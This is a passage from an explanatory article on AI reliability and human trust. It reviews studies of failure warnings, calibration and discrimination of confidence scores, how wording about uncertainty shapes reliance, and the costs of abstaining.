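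The researchers simulated the AI's answers so that they could control where the errors fell. Each person judged 30 items. On 20 of them, the AI was right 19 times. The other ten came from two groups on which it was right only 40% and 20% of the time, such as reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The warnings gave the AI's accuracy on that kind of item, or named the two categories it often confused.

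People with the AI and warnings did significantly better than people working alone on the review and bird tasks, but not on the satellite image task, where people already got about 90% right without help. Warnings did not produce a clear overall gain over the same AI without them on any of the three tasks.

The warnings helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI usually got wrong. Without warnings, people using the AI did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the warnings removed this loss. On the 20 items without warnings, people in the warned group were no less accurate than people who had the AI alone. People therefore seem to have relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but not when it was right. But they could already tell the woodpeckers apart themselves, so once they knew to distrust the AI, they could use their own better judgment.

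On the reviews, the warnings made no difference to accuracy on the items they covered. This is surprising because each review is either genuine or fake, so if an AI is right 20% of the time, you can be right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know what to do once they knew the AI was probably wrong. It may help to tell users what to do as well as how often the AI is wrong.

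### Who writes the lessons, and how long they last

All these methods require someone who already knows where the AI is reliable. The researchers needed hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, the AI's answers to them and, for the 2023 method, a record of how well people did without the AI. A hospital or a software company might collect this for a narrow task, but nobody has an answer key for everything people ask a chatbot, and the lessons can't cover failures that the test questions miss.

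Cabrera and colleagues suggest that users could report failures too, and that others could vote on which of the reported failures are common. This would work for errors that look foolish, but not for plausible wrong answers that few users notice.

According to Cabrera and colleagues, warning users about a known failure is useful until developers can fix it, because fixes are often slow or expensive and attempts to fix one failure can cause others. Failures that are frequent and easy to describe are the easiest to teach users about, but they are also the obvious ones to fix first, so those lessons may go out of date soonest.

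A lesson about one model may also be wrong for another. On the mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found four skills worth teaching for Claude 3 Opus and seven for Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with one for GPT-4o. Updates can change where a system makes errors, so each new version must be tested again, and users have to unlearn old rules as well as learn new ones. Warnings shown during use are easier to replace because the developer can change them without retraining users.

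### What "90% sure" should mean

A system could also warn users by showing a confidence level with each answer. The system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers with 90% confidence are correct. In this invented example, two systems each answer 300 questions and give a confidence level for every answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers, calibrated system | Right answers, overconfident system |
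|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 55 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 40 |

The usual measure of miscalibration is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the rows, weighted by the number of answers in each. For the first system it is zero. For the second, the gaps are 20, 15 and 10 percentage points, so the average is 15. Someone who acts only on answers marked 90% will get 10 wrong ones from the first system and 30 from the second.

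Calibration alone isn't enough to show users where errors fall. A third system could report 70% confidence in every answer and get 210 of the 300 right. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its users would be no better off than Gans's blind users, because its right and wrong answers would carry the same confidence. A useful signal also needs discrimination, which is usually measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The third system scores 0.5, and the calibrated system in the table scores about 0.71.

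Real models do about that well or somewhat better. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published measurements on realistic factual questions and finds they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The studies it cites date from 2024 and 2025, so the newest systems may score differently.

### What readers infer from the wording

The confidence in such measurements often comes from the probabilities a model calculates, but chatbot users normally see only the wording of the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about the model's confidence people miss as a result. In the main experiments, 301 people in the United States saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions, each with the model's explanation, and judged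 how likely each answer was to be right.

The models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers with scores of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. They also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

The researchers then had the models write each explanation at three lengths and with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain, as intended. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

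To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's probability, such as an unsure phrase on a low-probability answer. In these cases, readers were better at judging the answers' accuracy. But as with the MMLU lessons, knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them answer the exam questions better. Across the exam experiments, readers chose the model's answer in 82% of responses. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

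Phrases about uncertainty can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people in a simulated trivia game relied on an answer 92% of the time after "With high certainty it's", 68% after either "I'm fairly sure it's" or the neutral "I would answer it's", and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

Suppose the calibrated system in the table uses the three phrases for its 90%, 70% and 50% answers. At these rates, people would act on 63% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones. If it used the neutral phrase for everything, they would act on 68% of both. The phrases would therefore nearly halve reliance on wrong answers and only slightly reduce reliance on right ones. With the overconfident system, people would act on 63% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones.

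However, people can't tell right answers from wrong ones when both carry the same phrase. Of the 100 answers marked "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 50 are right, and people would ignore 48 of those along with 48 of the wrong ones. Such a phrase reduces reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones only to the extent that it appears more often on wrong answers. If a developer added it to every answer as a disclaimer, people would either rely on very few answers, right or wrong, or learn to ignore the phrase.

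### Refusing to answer

A system can also abstain, or decline to answer when its confidence is low. If the calibrated system in the table answered only when its confidence was 90%, its error rate would drop from 30% to 10%. But it would decline 200 questions, 120 of which it would have answered correctly, so users would lose 57% of its correct answers.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives a similar figure. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, a model would have to discard more than half of its right answers. If it answered 100 questions and got 75 right, it could keep at most about 37 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and would have to refuse the other 61 questions or so. Most leading models seldom refuse, so they give more right answers and more wrong ones.

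When a model refuses a question, users can't over-rely on its answer, but the same cutoff applies to everyone. If the model instead answers and states its confidence, users with different stakes can set their own thresholds, provided the stated confidence matches how often the model is right and users understand it.

### Failures that come with confidence

Confidence signals and lessons about failures can miss different errors. Users don't have to match a question to a rule to use a confidence signal, and the signal can vary from one answer to the next. But it can't warn them about mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. Bhatia's puzzle model made such mistakes on nearly solved boards. A rule based on test results could catch that failure, because testers can see the model lose even when it is confident, but the rule would help only users who recognize that kind of board.

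No study seems to have measured whether AI systems' stated confidence is least accurate on the questions where non-experts most need it, such as those about their own health, money or legal position. Calibration is easier to measure on exam and trivia questions because they have an answer key. A question about a particular tenancy agreement usually has no answer key, and the tenant may leave out the detail that decides it. A system could then be right to be 90% sure of its answer to the question as typed and still be wrong about the tenant's case.
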